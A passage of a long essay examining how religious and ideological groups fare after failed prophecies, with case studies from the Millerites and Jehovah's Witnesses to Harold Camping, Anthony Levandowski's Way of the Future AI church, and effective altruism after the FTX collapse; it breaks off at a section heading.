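Nelson Barbour, an Adventist, expected Christ to return by 1874. When nothing visible happened, he concluded that Christ had come invisibly. Charles Taze Russell, who founded the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses, accepted this explanation. Russell's followers then expected God's kingdom to replace human governments in 1914. The First World War broke out that year, which they could cite as support, and the Witnesses later taught that Christ had begun to rule from heaven in 1914.

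Members also had expectations for 1918, 1925 and 1975. Critics often add 1874, which is unfair to Russell because he adopted that date after it had passed. From 1966, the leadership's publications announced that 6,000 years of human history would end in autumn 1975. The leadership never flatly predicted Armageddon for that year, but many members concluded that it would come then.

The Witnesses are a good test of whether failed predictions make people recruit more, because they preach from door to door and keep records of it. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt reviewed their history in 1970 and found that failed predictions led to less recruiting, according to Kelly's paper on Martin's group. Richard Singelenberg, who studied Dutch Witnesses after 1975, also concluded that failure had hurt recruiting. The organization's yearly reports fit these findings, showing about 295,000 baptisms worldwide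 in 1975 and about 95,000 in 1978. Some of the 1975 converts had presumably hurried to join before the end, so a drop was likely anyway, but the 1978 figure was also well below the roughly 164,000 baptisms of 1970.

After the world did not end in 1975, the number of active Jehovah's Witnesses fell by about 3 percent between 1976 and 1978, but it passed its old peak by 1980 and is now around nine million. By 1975 the organization had been developing its doctrine for a century, and its weekly routine of meetings and preaching did not depend on any date. For many members, leaving also meant losing most of their friends. A new group built around a single prediction lacks the established doctrine, routine and social ties that helped hold the Witnesses together.

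### Two groups that prepared for nuclear war

In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal church whose members had gone into fallout shelters on 4 July to await a nuclear attack. They expected to emerge with miraculous healing powers and convert the survivors. After 42 days their prophet, whom the researchers called Mrs Shepard, told them to come out. At church a few hours later she asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread her recorded prophecies, decided that these had never predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. Although reporters were present throughout, members did not try to win converts.

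Drawing on the same study as Melton, *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that only 103 of the 135 people who entered the shelters stayed for the full 42 days. Nearly a quarter had therefore left before Mrs Shepard asked her question. Melton cites this church as a group that failure strengthened, but he writes as though all 135 had stayed.

Balch and colleagues observed a group from inside with the permission of its leader, Leland Jensen. Jensen was a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, who belonged to a breakaway branch of the Baha'i faith. While in prison for sexually molesting a 15-year-old patient, he came to believe that he was Joshua, a high priest foretold in the Bible. He predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980, and wrote that any religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. About 150 people in four states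 planned to enter shelters. Some had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near him, and others had gone into debt to build shelters. The group met all five of the conditions under which Festinger and his co-authors expected a failed prophecy to increase recruiting. It had also recruited actively before the date, so any change should have been easy to see.

Nobody in the main Missoula shelter commented when 5:55 passed. That evening some believers went to a restaurant with one of the researchers, and nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen reset the date for 7 May and then for 22 or 23 May, and later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". When the group finally met on 16 May, he brought a large box of his books and urged everyone to teach as never before, but nobody took a copy. About 80 people had come to the dinner on the eve of the predicted war. Attendance fell to 36 at the May meeting and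 to 11 by late September.

Those figures exaggerate the loss of belief. Some of the 80 had been curious friends and relatives, and several members said they were simply worn out. Six months later, the researchers could find only four people in Missoula who had rejected Jensen's claim to be the promised Joshua. Outside Montana, almost everyone had rejected it, including the whole Arkansas group. Balch and colleagues think Jensen's group and Mrs Shepard's fared differently because of how believers lived through the failure. Her shelters were linked by intercom, so her leaders could deal with doubts as they arose, but his followers were scattered and he had made no plan for reaching them. That fits the defections in distant states, though members there probably also had weaker ties to him to begin with.

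*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) covers the group up to the mid-1990s, by which time twenty of its predicted dates had passed. Jensen predicted a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. His deputy, Neal Chase, made eighteen predictions in the 1990s, mostly that terrorists would destroy New York with a nuclear bomb. After each failure the two men sent out press releases and gave interviews, much as dissonance theory would predict. Chase claimed a "100 percent track record". Ordinary members, by contrast, made hardly any preparations for the comet, and after later dates some didn't bother to explain the failure. One former official of the group said, "I think we're immune to it now."

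The group still existed in 1994, with 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. It had acquired councils, elected officers and a choir. Its main activity had shifted from preparing for the end to running the organization, a change the researchers call goal displacement. Members left in growing numbers in the 1990s, but they cited doctrinal disputes and a governing council that interfered in their private lives.

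### Harold Camping and the money experiment

Harold Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian network based in Oakland, California. He announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011, with great earthquakes at six in the evening, and that the world would end on 21 October. He had calculated the dates himself from numbers in the Bible. His followers advertised the May date on billboards across the United States. In an interview reproduced on the blog Aphelis, a reporter asked him whether he would start to worry if six o'clock came without an earthquake. Camping refused to think about it, saying, "God is not playing games."

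*The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) tested whether Camping's followers were as sure as they sounded. Before 21 May, the economists offered them choices between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later. Anyone who expected to be in heaven by then would have no use for the later payment. The economists offered the same choices to a group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but set no date for it. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few dollars more, but almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500.

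These choices suggest roughly how sure the followers were. Suppose that a follower cares only about the money and thinks it will be worthless if Camping is right. Waiting for $500 is then the better choice unless the follower puts the chance that Camping is wrong below 5 in 500, or 1 percent. The comparison with the Adventists makes it unlikely that the followers were merely impatient or doubted that the economists would pay.

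Accepting the $500 may also have felt like betraying God. The economists' model allows for this because it treats faith as something people demand for what it promises. This follows Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. A believer who thinks salvation depends on keeping faith would turn down $500 even with some doubt about the date. The experiment therefore shows that the followers were sincere enough to give up real money, but the 99 percent certainty figure holds only if they treated the offer as an ordinary bet.

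Camping decided that 21 May had been "an invisible judgment day" and still expected the world to end in October. In March 2012, after October had passed too, he wrote that setting dates had been sinful and that he would not look for any more. He died the following year. Family Radio sold some of its stations but survived, and in 2018 it stopped broadcasting his teachings.

### How groups explain a failed date

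In 1972 Zygmunt described three ways groups adapt when a prophecy fails. They may admit an error in the date and set another, blame a person or force for interfering, or claim that the prophecy came true, at least in part. Melton thinks most groups that try a new date end up claiming fulfilment, because fewer people accept each new date. This happened to the Millerites, and by the time Jensen reached his third date in May 1980, the researchers could find nobody who believed in it.

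When a predicted event does not visibly occur, a group may claim that it happened in a way only believers can perceive, which Melton calls spiritualization. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. Several doctors agreed that she was pregnant, but no child came, and she died soon after the symptoms faded. One of her followers, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Most believers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and when that did not happen he lost his following to John Wroe, who said that God's people faced a period of testing with no fixed end.

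The Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups in Britain and America, expected a visible event involving atomic energy by Christmas 1967. A year later, a member in Michigan wrote that a great release of spiritual energies had taken place, and that people could feel it without understanding it. Melton says such a reinterpretation does a group little harm, since it admits only a slight error of perception. But the group loses the urgency that a date provided. Jensen's followers, for example, had little interest in preparing for the end once it could come at any time.

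Some leaders match a failed prophecy to a real event. Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. Three months after that date, terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a conventional bomb. Chase found a verse in Daniel about lives "prolonged for a season", took a season to mean three months, and declared the prediction correct.

Leaders can also blame the members. In 1976 *The Watchtower*, the Witnesses' main magazine, told readers disappointed about 1975 that their own understanding had rested on wrong premises. Four years later it conceded that its publications had helped to raise their hopes. Jensen compared himself to Noah. In Baha'i teaching, Noah predicted the flood several times before it came, and the early failures separated the faithful from the rest. This kind of explanation rewards members who stay, because staying means they passed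 the test.

None of these explanations seems to hold a group together unless its members also spend time with one another. Within about a week of his first failed date, Jensen had offered the story of Noah, a claim that worldwide press coverage had fulfilled a verse of Revelation, and a report of a Soviet satellite carrying nuclear warheads. His group still fell apart for the summer. Edson's Adventists had no explanation when they left the barn, but they had spent the night together and had somewhere to go next. Melton calls it reaffirmation when members meet, sing, pray and encourage one another until they can face the question of what went wrong.

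Members who have been through one failure may also prepare for the next. Before the 1986 comet, Jensen's followers were already offering their old excuses in advance, saying that God might be testing them again, or that Jensen was "only a man" and could be mistaken. In the 1990s one of his most loyal supporters advised newcomers not to trust Chase's dates, and by 1993 Jensen and Chase were hedging too.

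### Whether most groups survive

Melton gives two reasons for expecting groups to last. A prediction is only one part of a religion, so believers can lose it and keep their other beliefs, rituals and friendships. Members also seldom think the prophecy failed, because they decide they misunderstood the predicted event. Lorne Dawson, a sociologist of religion, surveyed the case studies in 1999. In a passage that Aphelis quotes, he called the results mixed but agreed with Festinger and his co-authors that "many groups will survive", though he thought the reasons were more complicated than the ones they gave.

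Dawson's claim that "many" groups survive is weaker than Melton's "generally", and it is compatible with Kelly's claim that demise is the most common outcome. If 40 groups out of 100 survived, Dawson and Kelly could both be right. Kelly argues that the literature over-represents survivors, and that demise is the most common outcome even in the published case studies. His cases include the Millerites and Jensen's Baha'is, and both show how much such a count depends on how survival is defined.

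| Group and date | Recruiting soon afterwards | What was left later |
|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1844 | Edson's group comforted members instead | Several rival Adventist churches |
| Mrs Shepard's church, about 1960 | No increase | Members still firm at follow-up interviews |
| Universal Link, 1967 | No noticeable increase | Members reinterpreting the event a year later |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | Fell sharply | The same organization, much larger |
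| Jensen's Baha'is, 1980 | Almost stopped for the summer | Fewer than 90 members in 1994 |
| Family Radio, 2011 | Ended its billboard campaign | A smaller network without Camping's teachings |

No row of the table gives much support to the claim that failure makes groups recruit. If a group survives whenever some organization carries on its name or ideas, most of the table supports Melton. If survival means that the same people still belong to the same group, the table supports Kelly better, because the Millerites scattered into rival churches and Jensen lost nearly all his followers outside Montana. The second definition is needed to predict what will happen to a movement's members, though a historian of ideas may care more about the first.

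The table is also a poor guide to a group's odds of survival, because it is not a random sample. Groups that dissolve leave few papers and nobody to interview, while survivors have archives and meeting places, so scholars study survivors more often. Judging the odds from the studied groups therefore overstates survival, an error called survivorship bias. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 groups set a date that fails, and that 80 dissolve and 20 survive. If scholars study a tenth of the dissolved groups and nine tenths of the survivors, the published record holds 8 groups that dissolved and 18 that survived. Even if all 26 studies are accurate, the record shows a survival rate of 69 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

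The bias toward studying survivors makes Kelly's count of the published cases more striking. Suppose the record instead held 10 survivors and 16 groups that dissolved, and scholars had again studied about 90 percent of all survivors and 10 percent of all dissolved groups. There would then have been about 11 survivors and 160 dissolved groups in total, a survival rate of about 6 percent. These numbers are invented too. Nobody knows what shares scholars have really studied, though the share is probably higher for groups that ended spectacularly.

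Even a reliable count would not establish the claim in Kelly's title, that failed prophecies are fatal. Small new religions often dissolve without setting a date. If 80 of 100 groups ended within ten years of a failed prophecy, but 70 of 100 similar groups without one ended over the same period, the failure would account for only about 10 of the 80. To measure its effect, researchers would need to find comparable groups before any date had passed and then follow all of them. The studies of Martin's and Jensen's groups did begin before the date, but two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Martin's group dissolved after heavy interference from its observers, and Jensen's shrank but carried on.

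### Why the source of a prophecy matters

Kelly also finds that groups fare better when they base a prophecy on an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a new revelation or a leader who claims to be divine or psychic. This is probably because followers can reject an interpretation and still trust its source. When Christ did not appear in 1844, a Millerite could conclude that Miller had misread the Book of Daniel and still trust the book. Martin's followers had only her word for what the aliens had told her, so if the messages were wrong, they had little other basis for their beliefs. Balch and colleagues make the same point about Jensen's followers, who could return to more than a century of Baha'i teaching.

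Chase said that he and Jensen only interpreted what was already in the Bible. "We can't be false prophets because we don't claim to be prophets," he said. According to Deuteronomy, a prophecy that doesn't come true was never from God, so a Christian who claims direct revelation takes a serious risk by naming a date, while a student of scripture who gets a sum wrong has made an ordinary human mistake. Forecasts about AI that rest on public data have a similar advantage, since other people can find the error and keep the rest.

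The pattern has exceptions. Southcott relied on her own visions, yet groups that honoured her, including the Panacea Society in Bedford, lasted for two centuries. Her case is hard to classify, though, because she tied her visions closely to the Book of Revelation. Size may also explain part of the pattern. Miller's argument from the Bible could reach every Protestant in America, so he drew tens of thousands of people, and a small fraction of them was enough to found a church.

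Members can also leave a movement more easily when people outside it accept the same authority. A disappointed Millerite could go back to a Methodist or Baptist congregation without giving up the Bible or, in many cases, the belief that Christ would return one day.

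## Way of the Future, the first registered AI church

Way of the Future shows that a group can end without a failed prophecy. It expected machines to overtake people "relatively soon" but set no date, and it dissolved after five years. Newspapers in the United States and Britain covered it, but none seems to have found a service to attend or a follower to interview.

### The creed and the bank balance

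Anthony Levandowski, a robotics engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded the church in September 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in California. Hardly anyone noticed until Wired magazine found the state filing two years later. Hackett (2017), in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI*, reported that the church's stated aim was to promote "the realization of a Godhead" built on AI and to improve society by worshipping it. University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* points out that "realization" could mean either discovering a god that already exists or building one. Levandowski seems to have meant building one, since he told Wired that people were going to create an AI that would "effectively be a god". He could think of no other word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean a god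 who makes lightning.

PJ Media's *Ex-Google Executive Registers First Church of AI With IRS* (2017) quotes the church's website, which called for a "peaceful and respectful transition" in which people would come to share control of the planet with machines. The church argued that nobody could stop superintelligence because its developers stood to make so much money in the short term. People should therefore raise it like a gifted child, teaching it right from wrong rather than locking it up for fear that it might rebel. The church also said machines should have rights, and that in return they might treat humanity "like a beloved elder who created it". These beliefs are close to Wessinger's progressive millennialism, though European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* finds more fear than hope in them and describes a religion for placating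 a dangerous god.

The church's papers for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, listed Levandowski as its "Dean" and mentioned workshops around the San Francisco Bay Area, to begin in 2017. According to Wired, the church expected $20,000 in gifts, $20,000 in other income and only $1,500 in membership fees in its budget for that year.

Way of the Future was dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down*. The news came out in February 2021, and Epstein gives that month as the date of the closure. Graziosi (2021), in *Alexander Levandowski*, reported that the church's last $175,172 went to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Levandowski said that the George Floyd protests had inspired the gift and that he had been thinking of closing the church for some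 time. He didn't explain why he wanted to close it, and his views on AI had not changed.

The church's balance had reportedly stayed the same since 2017. If so, it collected no net income from members in those three years and spent nothing on workshops. Levandowski was rich enough to pay for events himself, so some could have taken place without appearing in the accounts. But Graziosi found that the church had never had a building and did not appear to hold regular meetings or rituals.

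### What registration proves

*If Not a Religion, Then What?* (2025), a paper on how governments might respond to AI religions, calls Way of the Future the first AI-based church registered under US law. US authorities avoid judging an organization's beliefs, so registration is not an official finding that a religion exists. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is a "Church" for Federal Tax Purposes?* (2025), a group with exclusively religious purposes can be exempt from income tax as a "religious organization" if it also obeys limits on private profit and political activity. "Church" is a narrower category, with lighter reporting duties and extra protection in audits.

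Congress has never defined a church. Since 1978 the IRS has used 14 criteria as a guide, among them a creed, ordained ministers, an established place of worship, regular services and Sunday schools. Some courts also apply an "associational test", under which a church must at least include a body of believers who regularly assemble to worship. The Foundation of Human Understanding, a religious broadcaster, passed this test in 1987 because it also held regular services for congregations of 50 to 350 people. It lost a later case in 2010, when it could no longer show that it held regular services. It argued that people who listened to its sermons at set times formed a "virtual congregation", but the court replied that these listeners could not interact with one another in worship.

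Way of the Future was a legal entity with a creed, but it would probably have failed the associational test if anyone had challenged its status as a church. It might still have qualified as a religious organization. Some tax scholars doubt that the test suits an age of online worship, but a law article featured on TaxProf Blog urges the IRS to adopt a definition that the courts developed, partly because church status limits outside oversight, which gives other organizations a reason to claim it.

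*If Not a Religion, Then What?* predicts three kinds of resistance to AI religions. Officials could dismiss them as parody, as they have the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, treat them as fraud, an accusation Scientology has faced, or restrict them under laws against cults and extremism. Commentators wondered whether Levandowski's church was a joke or a way to avoid tax. It seems unlikely to have been a joke, because he was still defending the idea years later. It would also have been a tiny tax shelter for a man who, by Epstein's account, had earned hundreds of millions of dollars, and the money eventually went to a charity.

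### The "couple thousand people"

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving the church and that "a couple thousand people" were involved. Gizmodo noted that the new version was less mystical. Levandowski described it as a way for people to understand AI and take part in the public discussion about it. He still expected AI to see and know everything and to guide people as God would.

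The number soon appeared in many places, including Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a record of events in contemporary religion. These reports repeat Levandowski's claim without adding independent evidence. He may have been counting people who had signed up on a website or written to him, which would fit a church that never met.

Later academic sources do not describe an active church. Ritter's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 University of Zurich article about Beth Singler's research, says the group has disbanded and does not mention the relaunch. *If Not a Religion, Then What?*, published in September 2025, refers only to a "potential revival". There was still no public sign of services or a named congregation in 2026.

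### Why publicity brought so few people

In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched the first American outpost of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, then new and almost unknown, try to win converts in the San Francisco area. Lectures, press releases and radio spots brought in practically nobody. The people who joined were mostly friends of existing members, or newcomers who had become friends with them. Lofland and Stark's 1965 model of conversion had seven conditions. A convert had to be under strain, inclined to see problems in religious terms, looking for answers and at a turning point in life. The convert also needed close ties to members, weak ties to outsiders and intensive interaction with the group.

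In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) checked this model against ten case studies of different groups. They rejected several of the conditions as badly conceived and found that others applied only to certain kinds of group. They singled out two conditions, emotional bonds and intensive interaction with members.

In 1980, Stark and William Bainbridge reported a similar pattern in Mormon missionary records. Roughly one in a thousand door-to-door approaches to strangers led to a conversion, compared with about half of the meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. The second figure exaggerates the effect of friendship, because a person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably already interested. The gap is still very large, and Mormon advice to members was to befriend their neighbours before bringing up religion.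 Everton writes in *Networks and Religion* that social scientists are reasonably confident that networks are crucial for both recruiting and keeping members. The Hare Krishna movement is a partial exception. It recruited many strangers in public places, but it then brought them into temples where they lived among devotees.

Way of the Future had no members whom interested people could get to know. Even Levandowski's colleagues seem to have had little to do with it. Forbes reported in October 2017 that an Uber executive with a supposed role in the church said he had not known about the role. The church planned workshops where interested engineers could have met, but there is no evidence that they took place.

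The church more closely resembles what Stark and Bainbridge called an audience cult. In their scheme, which Encyclopedia of Religion and Society summarizes, an audience cult has almost no formal organization because its followers only consume ideas. A client cult provides services to paying customers, while a cult movement tries to meet all of its members' spiritual needs. Publicity suits an audience cult, but anyone who read the Wired interview had already received nearly everything the church offered.

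### Why demanding groups can keep people

The economist Laurence Iannaccone asked in 1994 why strict churches often do better than relaxed ones. Much of what a congregation offers, such as good singing or help in a crisis, depends on the effort of other members. People can enjoy it without contributing, and if many do, the committed members get less in return for their work. A demanding rule, such as a dress code or a ban on alcohol, drives away people who were only half interested. It also makes life outside the group less attractive, so the remaining members give the group more of their time.

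Suppose 50 members each give four hours a week and another 50 give none. The average is two hours. If a new rule drives out 40 of the idle members and five of the active ones, the group's total falls from 200 hours to 180, but the average rises to about 3.3. This resembles evaporative cooling, except that here the group uses its rules to filter members. A rule that is too harsh drives out too many of the active members.

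Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a related idea, costly signaling theory, on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. The theory holds that rituals and taboos help people cooperate because only committed members will put up with them. Communes suited the test because they depended on shared labour and would fail if too many people shirked. Sosis and Bressler compared the number of restrictions and rituals in each commune with how long it lasted. Religious communes with more requirements survived longer, but the number of requirements made no such difference among secular communes.

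ProSocial World (2013) calls this strong support for the theory, but the secular result limits how far the theory applies. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport's work on ritual suggests one explanation. A religious rule can rest on claims that no experience could refute, while members of a secular commune can ask whether giving up meat does any good and drop the rule if it doesn't. The religious result is also only a correlation. A commune that was already doing well could ask more of its members, and an older one had more time to accumulate rules.

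A larger study of modern communes casts doubt on whether religion itself keeps them going. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker followed 454 American communes from 1995. Once they accounted for other factors, religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but the commune's population, land ownership and age did. Survival credited to religion may therefore be due to land or population. They did not test strictness as Sosis and Bressler did, and religion could still help indirectly, for instance by attracting more residents.

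Way of the Future asked almost nothing of anyone, so strict-church theory correctly predicts that it would inspire little commitment. But stricter rules would probably not have saved it, because screening out idle members helps only when the active ones already produce something worth sharing, and the church had no congregation to produce it. Levandowski also defended his creed with arguments about technology and economic incentives, so his followers could have questioned any sacrifice on the same grounds, as members of a secular commune could. Effective altruism's pledges and career changes are open to similar questioning.

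### A busy founder with legal troubles

Levandowski had other demands on his attention besides the church. In 2016 he left Google, founded the self-driving truck company Otto and sold it to Uber. Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, then accused him in a lawsuit of taking its trade secrets, and Uber fired him in May 2017. By the time the press discovered his church, many people knew him mainly from the lawsuit. Google later won a $179 million judgment that pushed him into bankruptcy, though Uber paid most or all of the debt. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of the sentence.

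These troubles could easily explain why the 2017 workshops came to nothing. They can't explain why the church achieved little in its first year and a half, before the lawsuit, though his new company might. They also don't explain why the relaunch produced so little. By 2023 he had his pardon and his money, and millions of people were talking to chatbots every day. But he was also running another company, so he may have lacked time.

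A group with members can survive a founder who has no time for it, or even one who is in prison. Warren Jeffs, for example, kept giving orders to his polygamist sect from his cell. Levandowski's absence was so damaging because there was nobody else to run the church.

Perhaps he never wanted a congregation. Much of the website argued for a view of how society should treat intelligent machines, and if he mainly wanted to spread that view, he might have counted the press coverage as a success. He probably wanted some members, since he planned workshops and budgeted for membership fees, but the budget included only $1,500 in fees. His creed also gave believers little reason to join, because it treated superintelligence as inevitable.

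The European Academy of Religion and Society attributes the church's failure to the content of its religion. It asks how anyone could pray to a god that does not exist yet, and finds no moral guidance for daily life and no hope of anything eternal. The lack of ritual probably mattered, but the Millerites were also waiting for someone who had not arrived, and they met, sang and prayed in the meantime. They had the advantage of believing that Christ could already hear them. Even so, people who expect an AI god could meet to talk, eat together or help one another.

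### Transhumanist groups that do meet

Some religious groups with similar hopes have managed this. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Lincoln Cannon and others founded in 2006, holds conferences where members speak under their own names. It does not worship AI, and most of its early members already belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the association did not have to create a shared scripture, a network of friends or an expectation that members give a tenth of their income. The Church of Perpetual Life in Florida, whose members hope that science will greatly extend human life, has met monthly in its own building since 2013. Its founders came from an existing circle of life-extension activists.

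Religious gatherings could also attract people in the San Francisco technology industry. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* describes the Hamilton Society, a discussion group that members of a Catholic parish started there. Attendance grew from 40 at the first event to more than 600. Well-known speakers, such as Trae Stephens of the defence company Anduril, presumably account for some of that growth, and attending a talk is not the same as joining a church. But the organizers had a parish's support from the start, and guests who liked an event could come back and meet the same people again.

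## Effective altruism before and after the FTX collapse

Effective altruism asks far more of people than Way of the Future did, and it has thousands of members who meet, work together and argue. Its worst crisis came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor. Members had to decide whether they could still trust their leaders, although no prediction had failed.

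### Pledges, careers and neglected problems

In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities. They drew on an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer first published in 1972 and restates in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). Singer argues that anyone who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, even if it ruined their shoes, and that people in rich countries can save children by paying for things like malaria nets. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile opinion piece, objects that obligations grow out of particular lives and loves, so a distant stranger can't have the same claim on you as your daughter. But Singer's argument assumes only that a child's life matters more than a pair of shoes, so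 it doesn't require the two claims to be equal.

The movement also asks people to change what they do for a living. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization named after the number of hours in a typical career, became known for promoting "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It later steered more people towards working directly on important problems. Members choose among problems by asking how much harm each one does, how far extra effort would reduce it, and how few people already work on it. They consider neglect because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth million.

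Effective altruism has no membership list, so its size depends on what one counts. About 10,000 people had taken Giving What We Can's full pledge by 2025. 80,000 Hours has reported that more than 3,000 people said they had significantly changed their career plans because of its work, though some would presumably have changed them anyway. The movement's annual survey drew 3,567 responses in 2022. Members are mostly young, white and male, and about 70 percent lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited in Nolan and Forlini (2026), *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

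Singer credits effective altruists with directing $1.4 billion through the charity evaluator GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. Some of that money came from outside the movement, because GiveWell also has many donors who would not call themselves effective altruists. Compact reports that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave $1.25 billion in 2025. A handful of very rich people therefore matter much more to the movement's budget than the thousands who pledge a tenth of their salaries. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, so the movement may soon have a few more very rich donors.

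### How AI became a leading cause

The movement's way of choosing causes led many members to shift their focus from malaria to AI. Singer's figures imply a cost of about $4,100 per life saved, so $1 million given to such charities saves roughly 240 people. Suppose that spending the $1 million on AI safety instead lowers by one in ten million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. That would save an expected 800 lives, more than three times as many. Longtermists would also count everyone who might live in later centuries, which makes the gap much larger.

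Nobody can measure a change of one in ten million. If the true figure is one in a billion, the same money saves eight lives in expectation, and malaria nets are 30 times better. GiveWell can draw on randomized trials, but a donor to AI safety has to rely on the judgment of people who have thought about the problem. Trust in leaders and experts therefore became more important as the movement focused more on AI.

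Concern about AI grew gradually within effective altruism. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* persuaded many members that advanced AI could escape human control. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Three years later Ord's book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten.

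Some members never liked the change, but others came to accept it. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) that he found the new cause "a little bit off-putting" at first but now thinks he was "totally wrong". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, insisted in the centre's *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety". He told AFP that AI now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

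### The collapse of FTX

While Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, MacAskill talked him into earning to give. Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm, then founded his own, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper, and his new FTX Future Fund promised at least $100 million in grants that year, with AI safety among its priorities. MacAskill advised the fund. Matt Reardon, who organizes in-person groups for the movement, remembers 2022 as the year its "ascent seemed unstoppable", with friendly press coverage and big groups at top universities.

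In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't pay them because Alameda had been using their deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The affair raised doubts about the judgment of the movement's leaders, who had held Bankman-Fried up as a model and taken his money, though it had no bearing on whether malaria nets save lives or whether AI is dangerous. In March 2023 Time magazine reported that some of his former colleagues at Alameda had warned several of those leaders about his conduct years earlier. Members who had relied on the same leaders to assess charities and distant risks could reasonably doubt those assessments too.

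Some critics blamed the philosophy itself. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, so someone who maximizes expected value without limits would always accept. After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is about one in 840. MacAskill replied to such criticism that he had long written against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Most members did not conclude that the philosophy was at fault.

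### What members told the surveyors

Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to the movement, was already running the 2022 survey when FTX collapsed, so it could compare people who answered before the news with people who answered after. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10.

| When people answered | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 2020 survey | 7.26 |
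| 2022 survey, everyone | 7.16 |
| 2022 survey, only those answering after the collapse | 6.95 |
| Follow-up, December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |

People who answer a survey early tend to be more involved in the movement, which could explain part of the gap within 2022. But satisfaction fell at every level of involvement. After the researchers adjusted for involvement, satisfaction just before the collapse was slightly higher than in 2020.

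In December 2022, 1,312 people also answered questions about FTX. Of these, 58 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the organizations that run the movement, 55 percent about the community and its norms, and 48 percent about the leaders of those organizations. Only 25 percent had new concerns about effective altruism's principles or philosophy, and 66 percent said they had none. Nearly a third had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Large majorities still tended to trust the main organizations, and more people thought the community had responded well than badly.

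The follow-up survey a year later was much smaller, with 398 respondents. Of these, 46 percent wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26 percent did not. 41 percent agreed that the movement had "a vacuum of leadership" and 22 percent disagreed. One of the researchers later said he put little weight on the leadership question because its wording was somewhat leading and people who were unhappy in general would tend to agree with it.

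Average satisfaction fell by about half a point between 2020 and the follow-up, which is less than a third of a standard deviation. But people who have chosen to belong to a community seldom rate it below 5, so half a point is a larger share of the range they use than of the full scale.

It is also unclear when satisfaction was lowest. The follow-up respondents were slightly more satisfied than they remembered being just after the collapse. But those whom the researchers could match to their 2022 answers remembered a score of 6.9 on average, when they had given 7.4. Perhaps they misremembered, or were thinking of some weeks later, when they had learned more about the fraud.

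### The members who had already left

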